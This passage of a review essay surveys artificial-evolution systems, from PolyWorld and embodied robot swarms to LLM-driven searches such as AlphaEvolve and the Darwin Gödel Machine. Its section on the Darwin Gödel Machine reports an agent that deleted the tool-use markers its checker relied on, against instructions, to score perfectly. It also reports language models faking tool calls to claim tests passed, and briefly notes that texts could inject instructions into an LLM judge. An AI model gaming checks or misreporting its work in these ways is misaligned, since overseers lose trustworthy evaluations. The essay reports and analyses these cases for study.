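H(X) is the entropy of the whole network, which measures how varied its activity is. Each term in the sum is the part of one neuron's activity that can't be predicted from the others. Suppose three neurons are each on half the time. If they act independently, H(X) and the sum are both 3 bits, so C is 0. If they always do the same thing, H(X) is 1 and the sum is 0, so C is 1. If two are independent and the third is on whenever exactly one of them is on, and off otherwise, H(X) is 2. The sum is 0 because the third neuron's state can be worked out from any two, so C is 2. Complexity is therefore high when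 neurons do different things but still depend on each other.

For about the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose significantly faster under natural selection than in the lockstep runs, which had no natural selection. The starting agents could not sustain their numbers, so they had to improve or die out, and more complex brains evidently helped. Complexity then levelled off under natural selection but kept drifting upwards in the lockstep runs. It was higher in the lockstep runs by about step 7,000, and significantly higher from about step 8,000 onwards. Average complexity ended near 0.275 with natural selection and 0.33 in lockstep.

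Yaeger and colleagues think that the agents' way of life was already good enough that most further changes to their brains did harm. The lockstep runs suggest that selection was still working and was holding complexity below the level that chance would have produced. Without that comparison, evolution might have appeared to have stalled. In three of the ten natural-selection runs, complexity rose again after step 20,000, apparently because a new or better behaviour had spread.

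They also tried using complexity itself, a trait that had helped agents survive, as the fitness score. Average complexity reached about 0.9, roughly three times the level in either set of runs, but the agents spun around in a stereotyped way that would have been of little use for finding food or mates.

### Geb and the case for natural selection

Channon and Damper built their own world, Geb, to test the argument that simulations need natural selection to produce new kinds of behaviour. They say artificial selection can only select for what somebody has specified, so anything new must come from elsewhere in the system. They cite Zaera, Cliff and Bruten, who failed to evolve schooling in simulated fish and concluded that writing a score for schooling could be at least as hard as designing the fish's controllers by hand.

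The argument is partly true by definition. When a high-scoring variant exploits something its designer did not know about, as Sims's toppling creatures did, Channon and Damper attribute the surprise to the designer's ignorance and do not count it as emergence. Writing a score for a behaviour nobody fully understands is difficult in practice, however emergence is defined. In a world like PolyWorld, nobody has to write such a score, although Channon and Damper accept that natural selection does not guarantee a continuing supply of new behaviour either.

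They chose neural networks over programs because a small change to a program usually breaks it. They argue that Tierra, an apparent counterexample, owes most of its results to its flexible way of matching marks. They cite one flipped bit that produces a parasite and another that lets a host resist the parasite and capture its processor. Longer programs would need longer marks, they say, so random changes would rarely find a useful match.

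Their objection to PolyWorld was that learning might explain most of its results. Agents with random brain layouts might have learned to behave just as well, in which case genetic evolution had contributed little. The later lockstep comparison is evidence against this, at least for the version of PolyWorld it used. The starting agents could also learn, but they could not sustain their numbers until their genes had changed.

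Geb's agents do not learn, and Geb has nothing like PolyWorld's energy store, which Channon and Damper thought might act as a hidden fitness function and dominate selection. *The Evolutionary Emergence of Socially Intelligent Agents* describes each agent's neural network as genetically determined. Channon and Damper wanted genes to work as rules for growing a network, so that evolution could duplicate a useful part and adapt the copy to a new purpose.

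In one run, the collective behaviour of one species put another under pressure, and the second species evolved a way to overcome it. Channon and Damper judged that Geb, despite lacking learning, produced results comparable to PolyWorld's but no better. Pichler's *Natural Selection, Adaptive Evolution and Diversity in Computational Ecosystems* (2009) calls Geb the only computational ecosystem to have shown lasting evolutionary activity, but adds that its agents' behaviour was extremely difficult to analyse.

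### Evosphere: detecting selection from family records

Geb's agents are simple, whereas Sims's creatures had bodies that obeyed simulated physics. In *The Road to Everywhere*, Miconi (2007) rebuilt and extended Sims's system, added physical combat, and then released such creatures into Evosphere, a small simulated planet. There they could damage each other, die and reproduce, and no experimenter chose the parents.

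Births and deaths alone do not show that such a population is evolving by natural selection, because luck might decide who leaves offspring. Miconi's test, called Fitness Transmission, needs only a record of who descended from whom. It measures an individual's fitness by its number of grandchildren and checks whether the offspring of fit parents tend to be fit as well, which is Lewontin's heredity condition. This pattern should appear if heritable traits affect success, but not if luck alone decides it.

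Miconi used the test to detect the onset of adaptive evolution in Evosphere. Unlike the lockstep method, the test does not require a second run with random births and deaths, but it shows less about what selection favours. Miconi also lists extreme stabilising selection as a limitation of the test. If selection removes nearly all individuals that depart from one successful type, the survivors may differ too little in fitness for a family pattern to be detectable.

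### Reproductive success as a reward

Natural selection changes behaviour slowly because it acts only through births and deaths, whereas reinforcement learning can use everything that happens during an agent's life. In OpenAI's Neural MMO, for example, agents learn to survive by foraging for food and water. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, object that this approach leaves out reproduction, and instead reward agents for spreading their genes.

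Let k(i, j) be the fraction of genes that agents i and j share. While agent i is alive, its reward in each time step is

rᵢ = Σⱼ k(i, j)

where the sum covers every living agent, including i itself. An agent with one identical twin, one relative that shares half its genes and one unrelated neighbour gets 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.5. When it dies, it gets a final reward for the copies of its genes expected to exist in later steps, with the distant future counting for less. An agent can therefore gain from a sacrifice that helps its relatives.

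In the simpler of their two worlds, five families, each with its own gene, lived on a grid. Agents ate, attacked each other and reproduced asexually when they were of fertile age and had stored enough food. The researchers describe four stages of behaviour during training. Agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. They then gathered food well enough to reproduce, but crowding led to more violence within families. Next they learned to recognise and spare relatives, and average lifespans peaked. Finally, old infertile agents let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed their food on to agents that could still reproduce. During this last stage, the population grew and lifespans fell.

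Abrantes and colleagues also trained agents with CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy, giving each method 20 processors. Reinforcement learning produced larger populations, longer lives and higher birth rates. When the researchers put the two best families from each method in the same world, the families trained by CMA-ES consistently died out. The comparison used a small network because CMA-ES scales badly, and the researchers acknowledge that CMA-ES was not designed for settings where other agents are also learning.

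Neither method is natural selection. Abrantes and colleagues train their agents with a reward that calculates a version of fitness, although they say that in worlds of this kind fitness is not defined anywhere and simply emerges. The genes identify relatives but contain no instructions for behaviour, and in the simpler world they never mutate. Without the reward, families would still grow and shrink, but the agents' behaviour would stop improving.

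### Larger worlds

More recent simulations run on much faster hardware. *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) puts agents with deep neural networks into a world with programmable systems that can, in principle, carry out any computation. The researchers hoped that agents would build up culture and technology over generations. The agents evolved rudimentary communication, agriculture and tool use. The researchers also examined how complexity changes with the amount of computing power.

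*What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes a project by Joseph Bejjani, Aaron Walsman and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute. The agents do not learn during their lives, and their small neural networks change only through mutation at reproduction. Agents that gather more food and water have more offspring. One world has 1,024 by 1,024 squares and 10,000 agents.

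The researchers varied what agents could sense and how large their world was. Where food was far from water, agents with better sensors, such as an internal compass, reliably evolved to travel long distances between the sea and the land. Sensors also affected whether agents evolved to fight. In small worlds, useful behaviours sometimes appeared and then vanished because of early accidents or the spread of mutations that were harmful in the long run. Larger worlds were more stable. An accident that kills ten agents removes half of a population of 20 but only 0.1% of a population of 10,000.

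These simulations can run tens of thousands of agents on a single graphics processor, and some have lasted millions of time steps. The team is now spreading them over several processors. Walsman wants to know what an environment and its agents need for a given behaviour to evolve, and does not present the work as a way to engineer AI systems in the near term.

### What the designers still decide

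| Question | PolyWorld | Abrantes and colleagues' families | Kempner grid worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scores the variants? | A designed formula at first, if needed, and then no one | The researchers' reward, which trains the networks | No one |
| Who makes the copies? | The program, when two agents meet and both choose to mate | The program, when an agent is fertile and has enough food | The program, when an agent reproduces |
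| Who removes variants? | Hunger, attacks and old age | Hunger and attacks | Lack of food or water, and hazards |
| Where do resources come from? | Food that grows at a set rate, and dead agents | Food on the grid, and food taken from victims | Food and water on the grid |
| Can heritable traits change any of these? | Yes, including lifespan and energy given to offspring, but not the mating rule | No, genes only identify relatives | Yes, including how agents gather resources, but not the world's rules |

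In PolyWorld and the Kempner worlds, the program makes the copies, as it did for Ackley and Littman's agents, but the agents' behavior determines when. Channon and Damper's worry about energy is reasonable, since an agent that manages its energy well will usually leave more offspring. But energy in PolyWorld, like processor time in Avida, is not enough to produce copies, because an agent that doesn't try to mate leaves no descendants.

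The designer's rule for turning energy into offspring still strongly affects what evolves. Pichler varied this rule in his own virtual ecology, where populations of drifters, foragers and avoiders evolved. Tying reproduction closely to survival could restrict how agents evolved, while separating the two could open up more possibilities. In this ecology, the diversity of strategies depended on the reproduction rule but hardly changed when he altered the energy supply or the number of obstacles.

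## Robots that exchange genomes when they meet

In PolyWorld, the program could add a new agent whenever two agents mated, but somebody has to build each new robot. Embodied evolution therefore keeps the same robots and copies only their genomes. Each robot carries a genome that controls its behaviour, broadcasts it to nearby robots, and later adopts one it has received. Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2017), in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, trace the term "embodied evolution" to a 1999 paper by Ficici and colleagues.

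### Eight robots and a lamp

Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002), in *Embodied Evolution*, built eight robots, each 12 cm across, and put them in a pen with a lamp in the middle. An electrified floor powered them, so they never had to stop to recharge. Each robot's genome was four integers between −8 and 7, which set the connections of a tiny neural network that turned readings from two light sensors into motor speeds. The robots' task was to reach the lamp. When one did, a built-in routine drove it back to a random place at the edge of the pen.

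Each robot also kept an "energy level", a number between 10 and 255 unrelated to its battery. Reaching the lamp added 127, and each broadcast, which sent one randomly chosen gene, subtracted 1. A robot with a high level broadcast more often and was less likely to replace its own gene with an incoming one.

Suppose a robot with a level of 200 meets one with a level of 50. On each pass through the program, the first broadcasts with a probability of about 200/255 and the second accepts with a probability of about 205/255. A gene therefore passes from the first to the second about 63% of the time, and from the second to the first about 4% of the time.

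In 140-minute runs, the evolved robots eventually reached the lamp more often than robots with the best network the researchers could tune by hand. Based on six runs of each kind, Watson and colleagues put the probability that evolution had done better at 93.5%. Many populations settled on a looping path, which was less direct than the hand-designed one but seemed to allow higher motor speeds.

These robots' fitness was largely designer-specified, even though no central computer ranked them or picked the parents. The researchers decided that reaching the lamp earned energy and that energy controlled copying. If they had rewarded time spent in dark corners instead, the same robots would have evolved to avoid the light.

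Genes could pass only between robots less than about 4 cm apart, a condition that was not part of the score. Watson and colleagues warned that isolated robots could not reproduce, and that the resulting pressure to stay near others might interfere with the task.

### mEDEA: a random draw that still selects

Bredeche and Montanier (2010), in *Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents*, dropped the task and kept the need to meet. Every robot runs their algorithm, mEDEA, on its own:

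1. The robot loads its genome, which sets the connections of its neural network.
2. For a lifetime of 400 steps, it moves around, broadcasts the genome to any robot within range and stores the genomes it receives.
3. At the end of this lifetime, it deletes its own genome.
4. It picks one of the stored genomes at random, mutates it slightly, clears the list and starts again.
5. If it has received no genomes, it stays where it is until a passing robot supplies one.

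The random draw ignores how well a robot behaved. Selection happens anyway, because a genome enters more draws if its robot meets more of the others. Suppose a genome reaches m robots, and each of them ends its lifetime with a list of n different genomes. The genome's expected number of copies is then

w = m / n

If every list holds four genomes, a genome that reached six robots leaves an average of 1.5 copies, and one that reached two leaves an average of 0.5. A genome that reached none disappears, no matter how long its robot kept running.

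Bredeche and Montanier tested mEDEA on 100 simulated robots, in 100 runs of 150 generations each. For the first 75 generations, the robots did not have to gather energy. They evolved to avoid obstacles but explored little.

After the rules changed, each robot used one unit of energy per step from a store of at most 400. A food item was worth 100 units, so a robot had to find four per lifetime to break even. Food also regrew up to ten times more slowly when most of the robots were active. The number of active robots fell at first, then recovered. The robots now travelled long distances and seldom circled, which kept them from getting stuck where food had run out. They also steered towards food in some situations.

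On average, the robots collected only about as much energy as they used. This did not surprise Bredeche and Montanier, because time spent gathering extra food could reduce a robot's chances of meeting others. A fitness score based on food collected would have favoured robots that gathered more.

When a robot ran out of energy, the simulation gave it enough to wait for a new genome. This stood in for the rescue a real robot would need from a person. Even with this help, the whole population died out in three of the 100 runs after the change.

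Bredeche and Montanier had no score to plot, so they tested whether the genomes had improved by making them compete. They took one genome from each of ten generations, copied each into ten robots and ran mEDEA for 100 generations without mutation. Across more than 1,000 of these contests, genomes from later generations generally took over more robots than early ones did, both with and without free energy.

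### MONEE: adding credit for a task

A swarm that only spreads genomes is of little use to its owner, so *MONEE* (Noskov, Haasdijk and colleagues) combined this kind of evolution with selection for tasks. *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben, 2014) tested the method on 100 simulated robots in an arena with 300 pucks.

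Robots collected pucks by driving over them and earned one credit for each. After about 2,000 steps, a robot stopped and became an "egg" for 200 steps, during which it received genomes from passing robots, along with each robot's current credit count. The egg ranked the genomes by credits and was more likely to adopt a higher-ranked one. To be copied, a genome had to reach an egg and be chosen over the others there.

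In 64 runs of a million steps, the robots collected few pucks until about step 100,000. The number then rose rapidly and was still increasing at the end. In control runs, where eggs chose genomes at random as in mEDEA, robots collected far fewer pucks and only by accident. Eggs received about 40 genomes per 1,000 steps in both cases, so the credits did not hinder the spread of genomes.

At first, neither the distance a robot travelled nor the number of pucks it collected made much difference to how many offspring it had. Selection for distance then rose, closely followed by selection for pucks, and after about 200,000 steps the number of pucks predicted offspring better than distance did. By then nearly all robots travelled far, so they no longer differed much in distance.

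Haasdijk and colleagues also report that halving the robots' lifetime strengthened selection for collecting pucks by orders of magnitude. They measured selection by the p-value of a test for a link between collecting pucks and having offspring. Some of the reported effect may come from sample size, because with shorter lifetimes more robots finish their lives in each time interval, and a larger sample gives a lower p-value even if the link is no stronger.

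The pucks came in two colours, which counted as separate tasks. Eggs gave more weight to credits for whichever colour was scarcer among the genomes they had received, so that the swarm would not neglect either task. When the researchers made a green puck worth 100 times as many credits as a red one, the robots still put considerable effort into red pucks. The nominal size of a reward therefore matters only as far as it changes which genomes the eggs adopt.

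In another experiment, the researchers wanted an even split between colours, but a robot that collected both equally moved at half speed and so reached fewer eggs than one that specialised. Most populations collected almost nothing but one colour without the weighting, and roughly equal amounts of both with it. When the researchers made the speed penalty severe enough, most populations specialised even with the weighting.

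### Poisonous pucks

In the main 2014 experiments, driving around helped robots find pucks and reach eggs. Haasdijk (2015), in *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*, made the task shorten a robot's life by using poisonous pucks, each of which removed a fixed percentage of the robot's remaining lifetime. At 10%, a robot with 1,000 steps left would have 900 after one puck and 810 after a second. He tried penalties of 0, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50%, with 32 runs of each.

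The robots evolved to avoid poisonous pucks when eggs chose at random, but kept collecting them when eggs chose by pucks collected. With penalties of up to 20%, these robots collected pucks at almost the same rate per step of active life as when the pucks were harmless. The rate dropped clearly only at 50%, and even then they collected many more pucks than the control robots did with harmless pucks.

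Haasdijk found this surprising, since a high puck count doesn't help a genome that never reaches an egg. A simplified calculation shows how it can happen. In these experiments, an egg compared two of its genomes and adopted the one with more pucks. Suppose collectors and avoiders are equally common, but poison limits a collector to 6 eggs in its lifetime while an avoider reaches 10. Collectors then supply 6 of every 16 genomes, or 38%. An egg adopts an avoider's genome only if both of the genomes it compares come from avoiders, which happens with a probability of (10/16)², or 39%. The other 61% of eggs adopt a collector's genome.

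By the same reasoning, when collectors are rare, comparing two genomes about doubles the chance that a collector's genome is adopted. Collecting can then spread only if collectors reach more than half as many eggs as avoiders do. Comparing more genomes at a time would raise this limit on the reward's effect, and adopting genomes at random would remove the effect.

Haasdijk compared the two kinds of selection using a rank correlation, which is 0 when behaviour and number of offspring are unrelated and 1 when they always rise together. In the control runs, the correlation between distance travelled and offspring stayed around 0.1. The correlation between pucks and offspring was clearly higher for penalties up to 20%, and slightly higher at 50%. *Influence of Selection Pressure in Online, Distributed Evolutionary Robotics*, which adds task selection to mEDEA, also reports an effect from weak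 selection.

A modest reward from the designer can therefore steer genomes that already spread by themselves, as long as it outweighs the spreading they lose by doing the task. This was easy in Haasdijk's arena because the environment selected only weakly. *An investigation of environmental influence on the benefits of adaptation mechanisms* overstates his result in taking it to mean that strong task selection can outweigh any selection by the environment. Haasdijk tried no penalty above 50%, and a severe enough speed penalty had already overcome the weighting in 2014. The paper's observation that researchers typically run such experiments in a single environment is fairer.

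### Genomes that reproduce in bodies that don't

| Question | Watson and colleagues' robots | mEDEA | MONEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scores the variants? | Each robot, under the designers' energy rule | No one | Each robot counts its pucks, and eggs compare the counts |
| Who makes the copies? | The robots' built-in program, one gene at a time | The robots' built-in program, after a random draw | The robots' built-in program, which favours high counts |
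| Who removes variants? | Incoming genes, which overwrite old ones | A fixed lifetime, or lack of energy | A fixed lifetime, which poison can shorten |
| Where do resources come from? | Eight bodies and a powered floor | A fixed number of bodies, and food in some runs | A fixed number of bodies |
| Can heritable traits change any of these? | Yes, including how often robots broadcast, but not the energy rule | Yes, including how many robots a genome reaches, but not the random draw | Yes, including how many eggs a genome reaches, but not how eggs choose |

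Fitness in mEDEA is endogenous, although its robots do not build copies of themselves. MONEE is closer to Avida, where programs also had to reproduce by their own efforts and the researchers rewarded some for extra work.

There is little evidence from physical robots. Watson and colleagues' swarm had eight members with four genes each, and the mEDEA and MONEE results here all come from simulation. In *Embodied artificial evolution*, Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012) call such systems "weakly embodied", because only the controllers are born and die. Evolving the bodies is much harder. In *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, Winfield (2024) describes an experiment by John Long's team on the tails of swimming robots. It ran for ten generations with a population of three, and the researchers made each generation's tails by hand.

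The fixed number of robot bodies also makes the conflict between task and survival milder than it would be in nature. In Haasdijk's arena, a poisoned robot became an egg early and its body was soon running another genome, so the swarm still had 100 robots however harmful the task was.

In *Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems Featuring Embodied Evolution via Spatial Mating*, Peterson, Srivastava and Prabhakar (2026) simulated a population in which each birth adds a new robot. They started with 30 four-legged robots that had to come near each other to mate. In one set of experiments, robots could mate only inside small zones and died at random, with a risk that depended on age. None of the 192 runs lasted the planned 100 generations. The population died out in 182 of them and grew past the upper limit in the other ten.

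When the program instead kept the 30 best walkers each generation, all 20 runs finished. Peterson and colleagues conclude that only removal by fitness kept populations stable. But a rule that always keeps 30 robots holds the population at 30 however it ranks them, so these runs do not show that stability requires removal by fitness.

Another set of runs made death more likely in crowded places. About 97% of those runs finished, but the robots became worse at walking. One likely reason is that a robot that walks well enough to reach a mate also ends up in a crowd, where it is more likely to die.

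## AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine: language models that write and judge variants

Nearly all the systems described so far vary their programs or genomes without regard to whether a change is likely to help. They flip a digit, add a little noise to a weight, or swap parts between two parents. The Core War experiments were an exception, because a language model wrote the new warriors. Researchers have used language models to write variants since 2022. Some now also use them to judge variants, or let them rewrite the programs that produce the variants.

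### Edits in place of random mutations

Ray avoided the fragility of ordinary code by designing a special language for Tierra. Another solution is to have a language model edit ordinary code. The model has been trained on many working programs and the changes programmers made to them, so its edits are far more likely to run than random changes, and some are improvements.

One step of such a search goes as follows:

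1. The search program picks one or more parents from a store of earlier programs.
2. It puts their code into a prompt, usually with their scores, and asks the language model for a better version.
3. The model writes an edited program.
4. An evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The search program stores the new program if it meets the rule for entry.

Suppose the task is to pack parcels into as few lorries as possible. The prompt shows one program that needs 112 lorries for a test load and another that needs 105 because it sorts the parcels by size first. The model might write a third version that sorts by size and also tries the fullest lorry first. If this version needs 101 lorries, it becomes a likely parent. The scores help to choose the parents and also show the model which parent did better.

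*Evolution through Large Models* (2022) introduced the approach with programs that build simulated walking robots. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes the language models in that work as "intelligent mutation operators". In Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023), researchers wrote an evaluator and most of a program by hand, and a language model rewrote one function in the program. For one problem, the evaluator counted the points in a cap set, a set of points on a special kind of grid with no three in a line. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions; the largest previously known had 496.

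AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, can edit much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, whereas applying Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49.

Searches with language models have since become much larger. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare evolution with a search that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026. Roughly 10,000 agents worked at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, and built on one another's promising results. OpenAI says they reached a proposed solution in about 88 hours, then spent 17 hours writing it out and checking it in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs.

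### Why better variation leaves the source of fitness unchanged

In the packing example, the language model affects which variants exist, and the evaluator determines which of them have offspring. If the designer switches to a weaker model, the search will slow down and may never find the 101-lorry program, but a program that needs 101 lorries will still outrank one that needs 105. If the designer keeps the same model but scores programs by fuel used, different programs will become parents. The designer therefore specifies fitness in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as much as in a genetic algorithm that flips digits.

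Controlling how variants are produced can still shape the result. *Heuristically Adaptive Diffusion-Model Evolutionary Strategy* (Hartl, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces mutation with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. The model is trained on earlier genomes and their scores, then produces the next generation. On a test with two peaks that alternated as the higher one, this method kept finding the current maximum, while most of a CMA-ES population stayed near one peak.

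Hartl and colleagues can also condition the diffusion model to produce offspring with a chosen trait. In one task, the score rewards agents for balancing a pole on a moving cart. Conditioning can steer evolution towards agents that also bring the cart to a particular place, without changing the score. Many ways of balancing the pole score equally well, so whoever controls variation can choose among them. Similarly, if a language model nearly always writes programs in one style, the search will probably produce mostly that style, even though the evaluator never rewards it.

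### Language models as judges

Some qualities, such as whether a story is good, are hard to measure with a program. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) uses language models both to write new texts and to judge them. The judging model rates each text's quality and classifies it, for instance by whether a story has a happy or a tragic ending. The search keeps the best text found of each kind, so the model's ratings and classifications determine which texts can become parents.

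OMNI, also from 2023, uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting and worth learning, given what the agent can already do. It does this because a program that rewards novelty by formula can generate endless trivial variations, such as fetching one object, then two, then three. The model selects the tasks an agent trains on, but does not select which agents have offspring.

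Fitness judged by a language model is also designer-specified, though less obviously, as long as the experimenter fixes the judge. When the model judges stories, for example, nobody has written down what makes a story good. The judge's standards come from its training data and the company that trained it, and the experimenter may be unable to predict its verdicts. But the experimenter chose the model, wrote the question and decided that the answer would control copying. A dog breeder who breeds only from show winners is in much the same position, and may not understand the judges' taste but can go to a different show next year.

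A text might also earn a high rating by flattering the judge or including instructions to it, much as Sims's toppling creatures exploited their test. If the winning texts became training data for the next judge, the designer would start to lose control of the criterion. Texts could then change the standard their descendants faced, as farmers and nomads changed their food supply. A program would still copy texts according to a score, but no one would have fixed what the score rewarded.

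### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use a language model to improve programs for some outside task. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the evolving programs are coding agents. They use a language model to read, write and run code, and they produce their own modified offspring. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

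The language model inside each agent stays frozen. What evolves is the code around it, including prompts, tools and the order in which the agent does things. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. From there, the system repeats this cycle:

1. It draws a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and its record on a task it failed, then proposes one improvement.
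3. The parent carries out this proposal on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on ten coding tasks and, if it does well enough, on more.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise, the system discards it.

Let α be the fraction of tasks an agent solves and n the number of its working children, meaning children that can still edit code. The agent's weight in the draw for parents is

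weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The first factor rises with the score, most steeply around 50%. The second falls as the agent has more working children. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of the archive. Take an archive of three invented agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
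| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

A has the best score but is less likely to become a parent than B, which has no children yet. Even C has a real chance. The rule makes the search explore neglected lineages by halving an agent's chance of further offspring after its first working child. This reverses a basic feature of natural selection, in which a bacterium that divides often contributes more and more to the population.

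To leave descendants, an agent drawn as a parent must also produce a child that works. An agent with a high weight can still have no descendants if it edits its own code carelessly. In the SWE-bench run described below, 51.3% of the children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made all the modifications.

### Scores before and after

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot contains programming tasks in several languages. They also tested versions of the system that each lacked one part.

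| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These Polyglot scores come from small subsets of the benchmark. On the whole of it, the improvement was from 14.2% to 30.7%.

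The changes were practical. Agents gained a tool that replaced a chosen piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. Some began to make several attempts at a task and use a model to pick the best. The agents evolved this judge themselves, but it only chooses among solutions to a task. Like the reward tables of the Capture the Flag players, it affects an agent's offspring only through the designer's score.

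The archive seems to have mattered most. On the path to the best SWE-bench agent, two agents scored lower than their parents, yet their descendants later beat all their predecessors. A system that always modifies its best agent would not have built on either one. EQU had evolved in Avida through similar setbacks.

The size of these differences is less certain. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so that result looks repeatable. Repeating the full system's SWE-bench run is expensive because it took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Runs without the archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each, so the full system cost more than twice as much for the same number of iterations.

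Some of the improvement carried over to other language models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during evolution, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The Polyglot agent kept much less of its advantage with the same replacement model, scoring 36.8% compared with 35.6% for the starting agent. The researchers describe both results as evidence that the gains generalise, but a difference of 1.2 points is weak support.

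### The agent that removed the markers

A separate experiment used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce how often agents invented tool calls. When an agent's language model was given a very long input, it sometimes wrote out a made-up call and result as plain text without using any tool, so it could report that all tests had passed when none had run.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 1 for avoiding such text. An agent that avoided it completely could score up to 2 by also using tools in every call to the model. The functions that checked for the markers were hidden from the agents.

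Over 150 iterations, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2.0 without tampering with the check. Its lineage had improved the records of tool use and tried various fixes, such as deleting invented tool calls from the text. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The checker found no markers in the model's text and so recorded no invented tool calls, although the problem remained. The researchers report that such tampering happened more often when the checking functions were visible.

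The agent changed the evidence that the evaluator relied on, which the agent's own code produced, without touching the evaluator itself. Ofria's programs in Avida also passed a test they could not edit, by behaving differently while it ran. A designer who wants to know what evolving systems can influence therefore has to check both who can edit the scoring code and where the measurements come from.

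### Agents that edit the improvement procedure

In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed prompt to o1 determines how to look for improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this part editable. A hyperagent is one program that contains a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which modifies the whole program, including itself. The first meta agent's instruction was simply to modify any part of the code.

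This matters most outside coding. An agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself, which isn't true of an agent that gets better at writing poetry. Two of the new tasks were predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. Over five runs, the original system scored a median of 0.0 on new examples of both tasks, while Hyperagents scored 0.710 on the papers and 0.372 on the robot. When people rewrote the original system's fixed prompt for each task, it scored 0.590 and 0.348, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. The main benefit of Hyperagents may therefore be that people don't have to rewrite the prompt for each task, rather than that they score higher than a system with rewritten prompts.

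During these runs, the meta agents acquired code for tracking scores across generations and notes on what had worked. To find out whether such changes helped in general, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested evolved hyperagents on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent and let it produce up to 50 new task agents. The best of these improved by 0.630, compared with 0.0 when the original meta agent produced them. Transferring the evolved meta agent alone gave 0.620, and transferring the task agent alone gave 0.100.

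A lineage can thus inherit a better way of producing variants, which a random mutation operator does not allow. But the benefit looks more like a head start than a lasting increase in the rate of improvement. When every part could keep evolving for 200 iterations, transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, again not a significant difference. Some of the early gains also came from learning the required answer format, because the first agent scored zero for not following it.

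*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of an agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. Unlike biological fitness, which counts descendants, this measure depends on how well they score on benchmarks. Live-SWE-Agent is a single agent that changes its own tools while it works.

### Breeding or a step towards an ecosystem

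Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign that AI development is "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. In a passage Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they stress that its exploration improves the system's own coding ability as well as its benchmark results. Boudry replies that humans chose the benchmarks, and that success on them largely determines which agents produce offspring. None of the agents reproduces on its own in the wild.

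The code helps to decide between these readings.

| Question | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scores the variants? | The user's evaluator | Benchmarks that the researchers chose | Tasks and evaluators that the researchers chose |
| Who makes the copies? | A language model, from parents that the program picks | The parent, when the program picks it | The parent, when the program picks it |
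| Who removes variants? | The program | The program discards broken children and keeps all others | The program discards broken children and keeps all others |
| Where do resources come from? | The user's computing budget | A fixed number of iterations | A fixed number of iterations |
| Can heritable traits change any of these? | No | Yes, including how well a parent makes working children, but not scoring or parent selection | Yes, including how a parent looks for improvements, but not scoring or parent selection |

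Boudry is right about the source of fitness. No edit to an agent's code changes the tasks, the formula for drawing parents or the number of iterations. An agent that made a thousand copies of itself inside its sandbox would have been very successful in Tierra, but in the Darwin Gödel Machine it would gain nothing, because the program draws parents only from the archive.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also say that tests on the benchmarks determine whether an "interesting new functionality" has arisen. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe their aims in similar terms, but their published algorithm keeps every child agent that runs and can edit code, whether or not it is interesting. They suggest that later work could keep only the most interesting agents.

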